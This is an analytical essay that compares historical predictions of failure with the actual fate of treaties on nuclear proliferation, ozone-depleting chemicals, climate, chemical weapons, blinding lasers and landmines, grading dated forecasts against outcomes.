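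The specialists were better at distinguishing declarations that would happen from those that would not. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to declarations that happened and 9 percent to those that did not, compared with 52 and 13 percent for the generalists. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. Of their forecasts above 50 percent, 23 percent were wrong (15 of 66), compared with 45 percent for the generalists (37 of 83). The researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger because it makes their field look important, but the specialists exaggerated it less than the generalists did. Both groups' 25-year forecasts were somewhat too high on average.

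One specialist said in 1997 that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them", and named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about. Many forecasters in the 1960s had missed this distinction between being able to build a bomb and intending to.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and the forecasters had about a minute for each country. The probability scale moved in steps of ten points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3 percent had to round it down to zero. The researchers had chosen slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance of being right. On a second subject, changes to national borders, specialists did no better than generalists. All the correct alarms concerned just three countries, so the hundreds of forecasts provide less independent evidence than their number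 suggests.

No one in the study predicted whether states would agree on a treaty, either. By 1988 the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was already twenty years old. The results show that some experts can identify the few governments determined to build a bomb, which is a different skill from judging whether rivals will sign an agreement.

### Doubts about the Non-Proliferation Treaty

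States adopted the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1968, and it entered into force in 1970. Members that already had nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear plants. In return they could expect help with peaceful nuclear technology.

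The Australian scholar Hedley Bull doubted in 1961 that such a bargain was possible. According to Yusuf, Bull argued that countries close to a bomb were unlikely to accept any arrangement that seemed to make the division between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots" permanent. The NPT did that, and nearly every country has joined it, including Sweden, Japan, West Germany and Australia, so Bull was wrong about most of the countries he had in mind. He was right about India, one of the most important, which has always given the treaty's unfairness as its reason for staying out.

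In January 1966, American intelligence analysts worried that competition might leave the United States and the Soviet Union unprepared "to give nonproliferation priority over other policy objectives". They wrote "may not", so they were not predicting failure. The two governments agreed on a treaty two years later.

The CIA came closest to a flat "never" in a December 1975 study, after the treaty was in force. In the study, quoted by the National Security Archive, it saw "no hope of preventing nuclear proliferation". It argued that materials and know-how were already too widely available for "international regulation to be effective", and that the most realistic policy was to delay new nuclear powers and space them out. The first claim was literally right, because Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built bombs later. But three countries in about fifty years is far fewer than a reader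 of the study would have expected, and South Africa gave its weapons up.

Others predicted that the treaty would not last. Its initial term was 25 years, and in 1990 the American analysts Joseph Pilat and Robert Pendley warned that most developing countries might refuse to renew it in 1995 unless the superpowers made significant cuts to their arsenals. Washington and Moscow agreed to large cuts in the meantime, so the members' decision in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely does not quite refute the warning. In 2004 a United Nations panel warned that the non-proliferation system was approaching a point where its erosion could become irreversible and lead to a "cascade of proliferation". North Korea tested a bomb two years later, but no cascade followed.

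On the five tests, the NPT does better than most of its doubters expected:

1. States adopted a text.
2. It entered into force within two years.
3. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain joined at the start, and France and China in 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never have.
4. Most members have obeyed the ban on acquiring weapons. The known exceptions, according to Asterisk, include secret work in Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria, Romania and North Korea. The promise to disarm is harder to score because it has no deadline, but the superpowers still had some 57,000 weapons between them when the Cold War ended.
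5. It is still in force, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### How much did the treaty achieve?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot explain why the forecasts of the early 1960s were wrong. When it entered into force in 1970, there were six nuclear powers rather than the ten Kennedy had feared. Most of the countries on the early lists of potential nuclear powers had refrained from building weapons without the treaty.

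Many of these countries had little interest in a bomb, as Beaton and Maddox noted in 1962. Others relied on a powerful ally for protection. In 1960 American intelligence expected European countries not to build a bomb for as long as they trusted the United States to defend them. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that allies of both Washington and Moscow gave up nuclear ambitions in exchange for protection. Sweden is harder to explain because it belonged to neither alliance. Its military ran secret nuclear weapons research in the 1950s and 1960s, while public opposition grew, and it never built a bomb.

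Cost was probably less of an obstacle than people might assume. A 1963 estimate put a plant producing two simple bombs a year at $140 million to $180 million, or up to about $1 billion in 2005 dollars. A rich country could afford that, though missiles or bombers to carry the weapons cost far more.

The best evidence that the treaty helped comes from the years after India's 1974 nuclear test. Robichaud compares the early NPT to a "white picket fence", which marked a boundary without stopping anyone from crossing it. India's test alarmed the countries that sold nuclear technology, and they drew up a list of items they would export only under IAEA inspection and formed a group to coordinate their rules. These controls relied on the inspections that the treaty had made normal, and they made a secret programme slower, riskier and more expensive. The treaty also gave neighbouring countries a way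 to reassure each other that neither was building a bomb.

India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all built their bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while nearly all its members went without. This is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason not to sign, so the pattern would look much the same if the treaty had no effect. The early intelligence estimates seem to have been about right that agreements could restrain national programmes but could not stop a determined government. The treaty probably had the most influence on undecided countries, though nobody can say with confidence how many there were.

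### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some forecasts fail because people believe them and act to prevent the outcome, which doesn't make the forecasts mistaken. Predictions of nuclear spread may have failed in this way. Kennedy said he continued the test-ban talks because he feared that 15 or 20 countries would have nuclear weapons. After China's test, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a panel to study how to stop the spread. Yusuf thinks both presidents may have been encouraged to pursue agreements by intelligence estimates from the late 1950s, which suggested that arms control could slow the spread. But he also found periods when governments ignored their analysts.

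Such forecasts are difficult to score because a warning can help prevent what it predicts. Counting every false alarm as an error would penalize useful warnings, but forecasters could never be wrong if they could always say that their warning prevented the disaster. A reasonable compromise is to accept that excuse only with evidence that decision-makers heard the warning, that they acted because of it, and that their action changed the outcome. Kennedy's forecast easily meets the first two conditions, since he was the decision-maker. The evidence for the third is weaker, because Sweden, Japan and most of the others might well have gone without the bomb anyway.

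Predictions that an agreement is impossible can be self-fulfilling. If officials believe that a treaty is hopeless, they may not try to negotiate one, and its absence then seems to prove them right. In 1975, a CIA study advised settling for delaying the spread of nuclear weapons. Nuclear exporters tightened their controls anyway, but if they had given up, the study might now seem correct.

Experts still worry about new nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues write that in 2022 many people saw Iran as about to become one. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that about two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb. Robichaud also points out that the NPT allows its members to enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes, so a patient government could come very close to a weapon without breaking the rules.

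## What was expected of agreements on ozone and greenhouse gases?

Agreements to protect the atmosphere mostly limit private companies, which make refrigerators, spray cans and electricity that people want to buy, whereas nuclear agreements limit what governments do with their own weapons. In 1985 governments failed to agree on any limits for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but two years later they agreed to cut those chemicals by half. The chief American negotiator said afterwards that observers had thought such a treaty impossible, but at the time he and others were much more hopeful.

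### How CFCs damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, plastic foam and electronics. They are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine sets off a chain reaction that destroys ozone, the gas that screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger in 1974. By 1987 companies were making about a million tons of CFCs a year, three-quarters of it in the United States and the European Community, according to Time. The American company Du Pont alone made nearly a quarter.

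### Did anyone call an ozone treaty impossible?

In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Talks on limits began in December 1986. Benedick, who led the American delegation, later told the US Senate that knowledgeable observers "had long believed it would be impossible" to reach the treaty that followed (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). He had told American physicists in 2001 that even during the talks, few observers believed governments could agree on any strong controls. Both statements are his recollections of what others predicted. He had a stake in the story and did not name the observers.

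In June 1987, however, Benedick wrote in a confidential briefing for the deputy secretary of state that an agreement was "within reach", largely on American terms (*Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, 1987). He had a reason to sound hopeful, because he was trying to stop other departments from weakening the American position. But delegates leaving a round of talks in Geneva that spring also expected to sign an agreement in September, the Los Angeles Times reported on 1 May. On 4 August New Zealand's representative, the atmospheric chemist Tom Clarkson, predicted that the European Community would accept a 50 percent cut (*Protocol expected to help save ozone*, a newspaper article digitised by Papers Past). The Community had first resisted any cut and then accepted 20 percent, and it agreed to 50 percent six weeks after his forecast.

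The depth of the cuts surprised people more than the existence of a treaty. Konrad von Moltke, an environmentalist who had campaigned for controls, said that the deal went "beyond anything I could have imagined 12 months ago". He had expected a weaker treaty rather than no treaty, and had thought a 30 percent cut was the best anyone could hope for. The columnist Meadows (1987) published these remarks on 8 August, before the signing. Von Moltke was recalling his forecast, but he was describing his own mistake after only a year, so this is better evidence than Benedick's account of what unnamed people thought.

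Official positions were a poor guide to what governments would accept. On 5 August 1987 a British minister, Lord Belstead, wrote to a fellow peer that Britain broadly agreed with the European Commission, which then favoured a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut. In September, Britain agreed to a 50 percent cut. When the peer asked why the government had changed its mind so quickly, Belstead replied that it had not been prepared to reveal its negotiating position "to anyone, not even to the noble Lord" (Hansard (1987)).

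### What changed between 1985 and 1987

In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had been thinning drastically every spring. "The hole changed everything," Rowland told the Los Angeles Times in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, because it made governments believe there was a problem. Governments did not yet have proof of its cause. As the talks opened, the Christian Science Monitor's *Geneva meeting on ozone focuses efforts to set world standards* quoted two NASA scientists who thought nobody had established a clear link between the hole and man-made pollution. Strong evidence against CFCs came from an Antarctic expedition that announced its first results two weeks after the signing, and from an international review in March 1988. The hole probably helped bring about the treaty, but the evidence of its cause can only explain why governments later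 tightened it.

In September 1986, before the talks began, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an American group representing about 500 companies that made or used the chemicals, dropped its opposition to international limits. The companies had reason to fear that the US would restrict CFCs on its own, whereas a treaty would also bind their European competitors. A court had ordered the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide by November 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further, and some members of Congress wanted to cut them by up to 95 percent whatever other countries did.

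The companies did not yet have replacements for every use, but they did not need them immediately. In a letter attached to Benedick's briefing, Secretary of State George Shultz wrote that American industry could probably manage a 20 percent cut with existing products. A further 30 percent cut would require new products, but companies would have eight to twelve years to develop them.

The United States still nearly reversed its position. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and several other officials questioned the science and opposed the second cut, according to the National Security Archive. Some departments also demanded mandatory verification and the participation of most or all potential producers. Benedick thought both were desirable but wrote that the departments were demanding them to prevent an agreement. Some supporters of the zero option in 1981 could also block an agreement by demanding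 stronger terms.

Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical at first, then calculated that the benefits of a freeze and a 20 percent cut were about 100 times the costs, mainly because these measures would prevent deaths from skin cancer. On 24 June Reagan initialled the options he wanted on a list from the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee. He chose an automatic second cut, which only the State Department and the EPA had supported.

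Negotiators still had to decide what to limit. The Europeans wanted to control only production. They exported about 40 percent of what they produced, so under such a limit they could have met their own needs by selling less abroad. American officials feared that limiting only production would give the Europeans a hold on the world market. The Americans wanted to control consumption (production plus imports minus exports). Robert Reinstein, an American trade official, recalled in an interview with ADST that he and a European friend settled on controlling both over dinner and beer. Neither had permission to propose it, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do so.

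Reinstein also negotiated the measures against countries that stayed out. Members would stop trading CFCs with them and could later restrict imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Otherwise manufacturers outside the treaty could have used cheap CFCs to undercut those inside it. Reinstein said that members never had to impose the restrictions because every country eventually joined. The threat removed the most obvious commercial reason for staying out, though it is hard to know how many countries would have joined without it.

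### From a 50 percent cut to a ban

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and 24 countries signed it. It froze consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20 percent by mid-1994 and another 30 percent by mid-1999. It also froze halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Because developing countries could increase their use for ten years, an American environmental lawyer estimated that the real reduction would be only 35 percent.

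Lord Belstead told Parliament a month later that the cuts should be enough to prevent depletion. But the review of March 1988 found that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. Du Pont refused that month to stop making CFCs, but about three weeks later it announced that it would phase them out. In 1990 governments agreed in London to eliminate CFCs in industrialised countries by 2000. Two years later they brought the date forward to January 1996. Over time they expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

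They could do this because the protocol required regular reviews and let members tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. *Climate Change Negotiations* (Smith 2010), an article by the chief American negotiator in London, credits the treaty's success more to this process than to the original text. The limits also gave companies a guaranteed market for substitutes. In September 1987 Du Pont had said that it would need five to seven years to start producing them and that they would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. According to Benedick, industry found solutions much sooner and more cheaply than people had predicted.

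The Montreal Protocol passes all five tests. States adopted it, it entered into force in January 1989, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined. Members have largely obeyed it, with at least one serious exception. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The treaty is still in force.

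The ozone layer is recovering slowly, although the hole varies a lot from year to year with the weather. The UN's weather agency ranked the 2025 hole the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, attributes its size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica and says it would have been larger still without the fall in ozone-destroying chemicals (*NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record*, 2026). Scientists still expect the layer to recover later this century.

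| Prediction | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong controls are impossible (unnamed observers, in Benedick) | Recalled | Illustration only |
| A 30 percent cut is the best to hope for (von Moltke, on his view in 1986) | Recalled, but before the signing | Too pessimistic |
| Countries will sign in September (delegates, May 1987) | Dated | Right |
| Europe will accept 50 percent (Clarkson, August 1987) | Dated | Right |
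| Substitutes will take five to seven years (Du Pont, September 1987) | Dated | Probably too pessimistic |
| The cuts should prevent depletion (Belstead, October 1987) | Dated | Wrong |

### Would India refuse?

India did not attend the Montreal conference. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the talks that ozone was a "rich man's problem" that needed a rich man's solution. A few days after the signing, Time warned that countries like India might be reluctant to cooperate, for fear of holding back their development. That was correct at first. But at the London meeting in 1990, rich countries agreed to pay into a fund that would help poorer ones switch to other chemicals, and India and China said they would join the Montreal Protocol. India joined in 1992.

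At that year's meeting in Copenhagen, India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, argued that a country like his could not possibly speed up its phase-out any further, according to India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. India ended nearly all its CFC production in August 2008, more than a year before its 2010 deadline. Nath was negotiating as well as predicting, so his claim may have been partly a request for more time and money.

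The same argument returned over hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which many companies had adopted in place of CFCs. Wang (2026) explains in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that HFCs do not destroy ozone but some trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. From 2009 several governments proposed using the Montreal Protocol to cut them. India objected for years that HFCs were a matter for the climate talks and that the alternatives were expensive. Its public statements gave people reason to expect it to keep refusing, and it did until 2015, when it put forward a proposal of its own.

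In October 2016 the members of the protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80 percent over about thirty years. Rich countries had to start in 2019. China and most other developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, while India and a few others won a later start in 2028 and have until 2047 to cut by 85 percent. The Kigali Amendment entered into force in 2019. China and India joined in 2021 and the United States in 2022, so it passes the first three tests, and it remains in force. Compliance is harder to judge because India's first limit is still more than a year away. Anyone who predicted that India would refuse outright was wrong, but would have been right to predict that it would refuse the schedule offered to richer countries.

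### What was left after Copenhagen

Countries had less success with carbon dioxide, which comes from burning coal, oil and gas in almost every part of the economy. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted binding targets for their emissions, but developing countries did not and the United States never ratified. Many governments hoped to agree on a broader successor at a summit in Copenhagen in December 2009. Instead, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short political accord that invited countries to write down their own targets. Adoption required consensus and a handful of states objected, so the conference merely "took note" of it. (Talks on plastic pollution and on emissions from shipping have stalled more recently.)

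Several informed people then doubted that governments would ever agree on a single system of binding cuts. The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that attempts to build a comprehensive system were unlikely to succeed, and expected a patchwork of narrower arrangements to persist. In a speech at Dartmouth College in August 2012, the chief American climate negotiator, Todd Stern, warned that insisting on a treaty structured to guarantee that warming stayed below two degrees would only lead to deadlock. He preferred to let each country set its own target. In November 2015, a month before the Paris climate summit, Secretary of State John Kerry told the Financial Times that the deal would not be a treaty and would not contain legally binding reduction targets like Kyoto's. Each of these predictions has a known date, but three are too few to show what most observers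 thought, and Stern and Kerry could influence the outcome they were predicting.

On 12 December 2015 nearly every government in the world adopted the Paris Agreement. Each member must submit an emissions plan every five years and report on its progress, but it chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. The final draft had said that developed countries "shall" adopt targets covering their whole economies. The American delegation objected because a binding target would probably have required the Senate's approval, and the word became "should" before the conference adopted the text.

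### Did Paris prove the sceptics wrong?

Anyone who said after Copenhagen that there would be no global climate agreement was wrong, because governments reached one in Paris. But the negotiators succeeded by giving up binding national targets, so the Paris agreement did not disprove the prediction that governments would never accept them.

| Prediction | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A comprehensive system is unlikely to succeed (Keohane and Victor, 2011) | Dated | Unclear |
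| Demanding a guarantee of the two-degree goal will lead to deadlock (Stern, 2012) | Dated | Consistent with events, but never tested |
| There will be no binding targets like Kyoto's (Kerry, 2015) | Dated | Right |
| It will not be a treaty (Kerry, 2015) | Dated | Wrong in international law |

Keohane and Victor's forecast is hard to score because the Paris Agreement includes nearly every country but leaves the most important decision to each one. Kerry probably meant "treaty" in the American sense of an agreement that needs the Senate's consent, and President Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement without asking for that consent.

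Negotiators have often rescued an agreement by weakening it. A weakened agreement should count against a sceptic only if it still contains what the sceptic said states would never accept. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests but kept a binding ban on all others. In 1987, the Montreal Protocol set a binding CFC cut that was half of what many scientists wanted, but the treaty made it easy to go further. In Paris, negotiators gave up binding emissions cuts. The Montreal Protocol is therefore much stronger evidence against pessimism than the Paris Agreement.

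The Paris Agreement passes the first two tests, since states adopted it and it entered into force in less than a year. All the largest emitters joined, but the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Nearly every other country is still a member. Many members have not met even the modest duty to submit plans on time. New plans were due in February 2025, but by the end of September only 60 members, responsible for 63 percent of emissions, had submitted or announced theirs, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*.

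The same report estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5 degrees this century if countries carried out their plans in full, and by about 2.8 degrees under the policies they already had. When governments adopted the agreement, the expected warming was 3 to 3.5 degrees. Some of the improvement is due to cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, and nobody can say precisely how much is due to the agreement. The agreement may have limited emissions somewhat, but its members are not on course to keep warming well below two degrees, the goal they set in Paris.

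## Were bans on chemical weapons, blinding lasers and landmines thought possible?

People doubted that a ban on chemical weapons could stop cheating, thought blinding lasers were too far-fetched to need a ban, and assumed that armies would never give up landmines. Governments banned all three in the 1990s. The United States, Russia and China joined the binding bans on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, but not the 1997 landmine ban, which other governments adopted without them rather than weaken it. In the Paris climate agreement, by contrast, governments kept every large emitter in by giving up binding targets.

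### The chemical weapons talks

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let countries make and store it. In the early 1980s, diplomats were negotiating a complete ban at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where all 40 member countries had to agree. The main dispute was over inspections, as in the nuclear talks.

In April 1984, The Economist wrote in *Chemical warfare treaty recedes* that the war between Iran and Iraq, in which poison gas had been used, had ended "any early prospect" of a treaty. It argued that the ingredients of chemical weapons were impossible to control because many had ordinary industrial uses. It said a worthwhile treaty would need frequent, unannounced inspections of chemical plants, which the Soviet Union and many other governments would "not be quick to accept".

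Later that month, the United States proposed inspections that no country could refuse. In July, the chief Soviet negotiator, Viktor Issraelyan, said the American draft had created "hopeless tangles" and that a treaty might be further away than a year earlier, according to *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* (1984), in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. American sources suspected that Moscow was stalling because progress might help Reagan win re-election, so Issraelyan's pessimism may have been partly tactical.

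Over the next three years, the Soviet Union accepted nearly everything it had resisted. It had already agreed in February 1984 that foreign inspectors could watch countries destroy their stocks. In 1986 it accepted inspections of weapons factories and the civilian chemical industry, and in August 1987 it accepted short-notice inspections of any suspected site, with no right of refusal. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987), wrote that many analysts had thought the American demand was meant to prevent an agreement. Some officials had supported it "in full confidence" that Moscow would refuse, as some supporters of the zero option had. After the Soviet Union accepted, American military and intelligence officials began to argue about what foreign inspectors might see.

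The Federation also forecast in December 1987 that governments could sign a treaty within a year or two if progress continued at the same pace. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992, and governments signed it in January 1993. The Economist was therefore right that no treaty was coming soon, and the Federation's forecast was about three years too optimistic.

### How the inspections work

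The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, making, storing or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that members comply.

Each member must declare its weapons, and the factories that made them, within 30 days of joining. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find on site and then monitor the destruction of the weapons. The convention allowed ten years for the destruction, with a possible extension of five.

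Inspectors also visit civilian plants, because a factory that makes pesticides may handle the ingredients of nerve gas. The convention sorts chemicals into lists by the danger they pose and their ordinary uses. A member country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous ones, such as sarin, for purposes like medical research and testing gas masks. Companies may use the chemicals on the other lists freely, but governments must declare the larger plants, and inspectors can visit them.

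If a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspects another of cheating, it can demand an inspection anywhere on that country's territory. The 1987 draft would have let inspectors in within 48 hours. The final convention gives the accused country several days and lets it hide equipment and papers unrelated to the accusation. Spring (1992), in *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, noted that the American government had admitted in 1991 that its earlier proposal to let inspectors go anywhere at any time was unrealistic. No member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

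### Could anyone verify the ban?

Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, thought the convention would fail even with inspectors. He argued that inspectors would be unable to catch a government that was serious about hiding its weapons, and that the countries most likely to use chemical weapons would refuse to join. He thought China, Iran and several Arab states might stay out. In the subtitle of *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Spring, 1996), he called the treaty "unverifiable" and "unenforceable".

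Many senior Americans agreed with him. In April 1997, three former defence secretaries, James Schlesinger, Donald Rumsfeld and Caspar Weinberger, testified against ratification at a hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. A fourth, Dick Cheney, sent a letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Cohen, Albright Lobby for Chemical Arms Pact* reported that all four thought compliance would be impossible to verify or enforce. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, had said he could not claim "high confidence" in detecting violations, according to a speech in the U.S. Senate's record. The Senate still approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, and it entered into force five days later.

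Spring was mostly wrong about who would stay out. China and Iran both joined in 1997, as did the United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks. Nearly every other country has joined since, although Egypt and North Korea have not, and Israel signed without ratifying. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and have destroyed all of them under inspection. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both well after the final deadline of 2012.

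The critics had a better case on hidden weapons. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in August 2013, when its government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. It joined a few weeks later, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that it kept using chemical weapons after joining, including in a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. In 2018, months after Russia had finished destroying its declared stocks, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

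Spring had written that only a threat of force would deter a determined government, and that such a threat was highly unlikely. The Syrian case suggests that the threat was necessary, but more likely than he thought. He also inferred from the problem of hidden weapons that the convention would achieve little beyond disarming the United States. That was his larger mistake, since Russia destroyed even more chemical weapons than the United States did.

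| Prediction | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No early prospect of a treaty (The Economist, April 1984) | Dated | Right, it took over eight years |
| The American inspection demand is not negotiable (unnamed analysts, in Federation of American Scientists) | Recalled | Illustration only |
| A treaty could be signed within a year or two (Federation of American Scientists, December 1987) | Dated | Too optimistic |
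| China, Iran and several Arab states may stay out (Spring, 1992) | Dated | Wrong about China and Iran, right about Egypt |
| Inspectors cannot catch determined violators (Spring, 1992) | Dated | Partly right: investigators proved that Syria had used gas, but only after the attacks |
| No "high confidence" in detecting violations (Woolsey, by April 1997) | Dated | Right |

### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a strong enough beam can permanently blind a person. Sweden first proposed a ban on using lasers to blind people in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Sweden tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) reports that a few governments interested in the weapons objected, and that there was little discussion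 because most of the others "thought that such weapons were science-fiction". Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for the ban.

At four meetings of experts held by the ICRC between 1989 and 1991, opponents of a ban on blinding lasers argued that it was better for a soldier to be blinded than killed. Doswald-Beck found governments generally unwilling to add to the laws of war, and as talks on conventional weapons approached, most wanted to concentrate on landmines. She does not report anyone saying that a ban was impossible. A forecaster in 1991 would still have had reason to doubt that a ban would be agreed, because the few governments that wanted the lasers could probably block it and most of the rest did not care.

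By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding lasers, and the United States was the only country to oppose any ban. That spring, a Chinese company, Norinco, took a portable laser to an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising that it could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thought the prospect of these sales helped the campaign because governments could see that many armies would soon have such weapons.

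Human Rights Watch published details of the American blinding laser programmes in May 1995, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in July. On 1 September Perry announced that the United States would support a ban. Governments adopted one in Vienna on 13 October, as a protocol to an existing treaty on conventional weapons.

American support was conditional, as Perry wanted to ban only lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently. The protocol has the same limit. It allows lasers for measuring distance and aiming weapons, even if they blind someone by accident. It prohibits using or transferring blinding lasers, but negotiators dropped an optional ban on making them. Many governments said they would have preferred stricter rules.

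The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. In a press release that day, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC said that blinding lasers were the first weapon since exploding bullets in 1868 to be outlawed before reaching the battlefield. That may be slightly overstated, because in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) the ICRC had described an American soldier blinded during the 1991 Gulf War as one of the first known victims. But no army yet depended on the weapons, which made them much easier to give up.

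The United States, Russia and China have all joined the protocol, and there has been no confirmed use of a purpose-built blinding laser in war since. But the protocol has no inspectors, and nobody can be sure how widely armies would have used the lasers without it.

### How campaigners got a landmine ban

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, recorded that the Vienna conference that banned blinding lasers failed to complete another main task, tightening the existing rules on landmines. Governments agreed on modest restrictions when the conference ended in May 1996. Every country had to consent, so those that relied on mines could block a complete ban.

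Campaigners remember that almost nobody believed a landmine ban could happen. Steve Goose, a co-founder of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, told a Harvard audience in 2018 that "everybody said it was impossible to do," according to the Harvard Gazette's *One win against weapons could fuel another*. Williams, who had coordinated the campaign, recalled in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) that most governments and armed forces had called the idea utopian. The political scientist Jennifer Erickson also writes in *Changing History?* that people considered a ban impossible less than a decade before it happened. None of the three names a government that said so or quotes a document from before the treaty, so these recalled predictions can only serve as illustrations.

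The United States wanted to negotiate on landmines at the Conference on Disarmament, where it could more easily control the result. In 1997 Mexico and other non-aligned countries kept mines off the conference's agenda, as Rutherford (1999) recounts in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*. They wanted the conference to deal with nuclear weapons first, and Mexico also feared that a mine ban would take longer there. The conference required consensus and did not produce a ban, so anyone who predicted that it would not was right.

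Canada found a way round the problem. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 governments that favoured a ban, along with 24 observers. As the meeting closed, he invited them to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, according to Global Rift. Williams remembered that even governments that sincerely wanted a ban were "horrified". But refusing was awkward because they had just declared their support in public.

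Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a majority to decide. They never actually held a vote. Rutherford argues that the possibility of one was enough to discourage countries from proposing changes that few others would support. The United States arrived with five demands, which it presented as a package:

- an exception for mines in Korea
- a later starting date
- a different definition of an anti-personnel mine
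- stricter verification
- a right to withdraw in a national emergency

The other governments refused, and President Bill Clinton did not sign. Those governments had kept verification weak, partly to attract more members and partly because remote areas would have been hard to police. Rutherford thought weak verification mattered less than it would for nuclear weapons, because a few hidden mines would not threaten a country's survival.

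Even campaigners for the landmine ban underestimated how many countries would sign it. In a 2011 speech published by Human Rights Watch, Goose recalled that 89 countries had adopted the treaty text in Oslo in 1997, and that most campaigners only hoped all 89 would sign it. The campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize that October, and 122 countries then signed the treaty.

Goose also recalled that people later dismissed the treaty as a one-off. But governments used the same method to ban cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. It entered into force in 2010, and about 110 countries belong to it. The United States, Russia and China again stayed out.

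Erickson argues that campaigners had to compromise more after the mine ban, because strong military powers had learned to weaken such treaties or use new technology to evade them. The cluster munitions convention, for example, exempts weapons that release fewer than ten explosives, provided each explosive can find a single target and disable itself if it fails to explode.

### Did the bans change countries that stayed out?

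A sceptic could object that a weapon is easy to ban once the countries that most want it have left the talks, and this is largely true of the mine treaty negotiations. If the United States had kept its veto, the treaty would have contained an exception for Korea or would not have existed. Rutherford, who admired the treaty, accepted that most signatories gave up nothing they needed for their defence.

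The treaty may still have had an effect. According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual report by the campaigners, 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Goose put casualties before the treaty at more than 20,000 a year, about three times the number recorded in 2025. The comparison is rough because early counts were poor and casualties also depend on which wars are going on.

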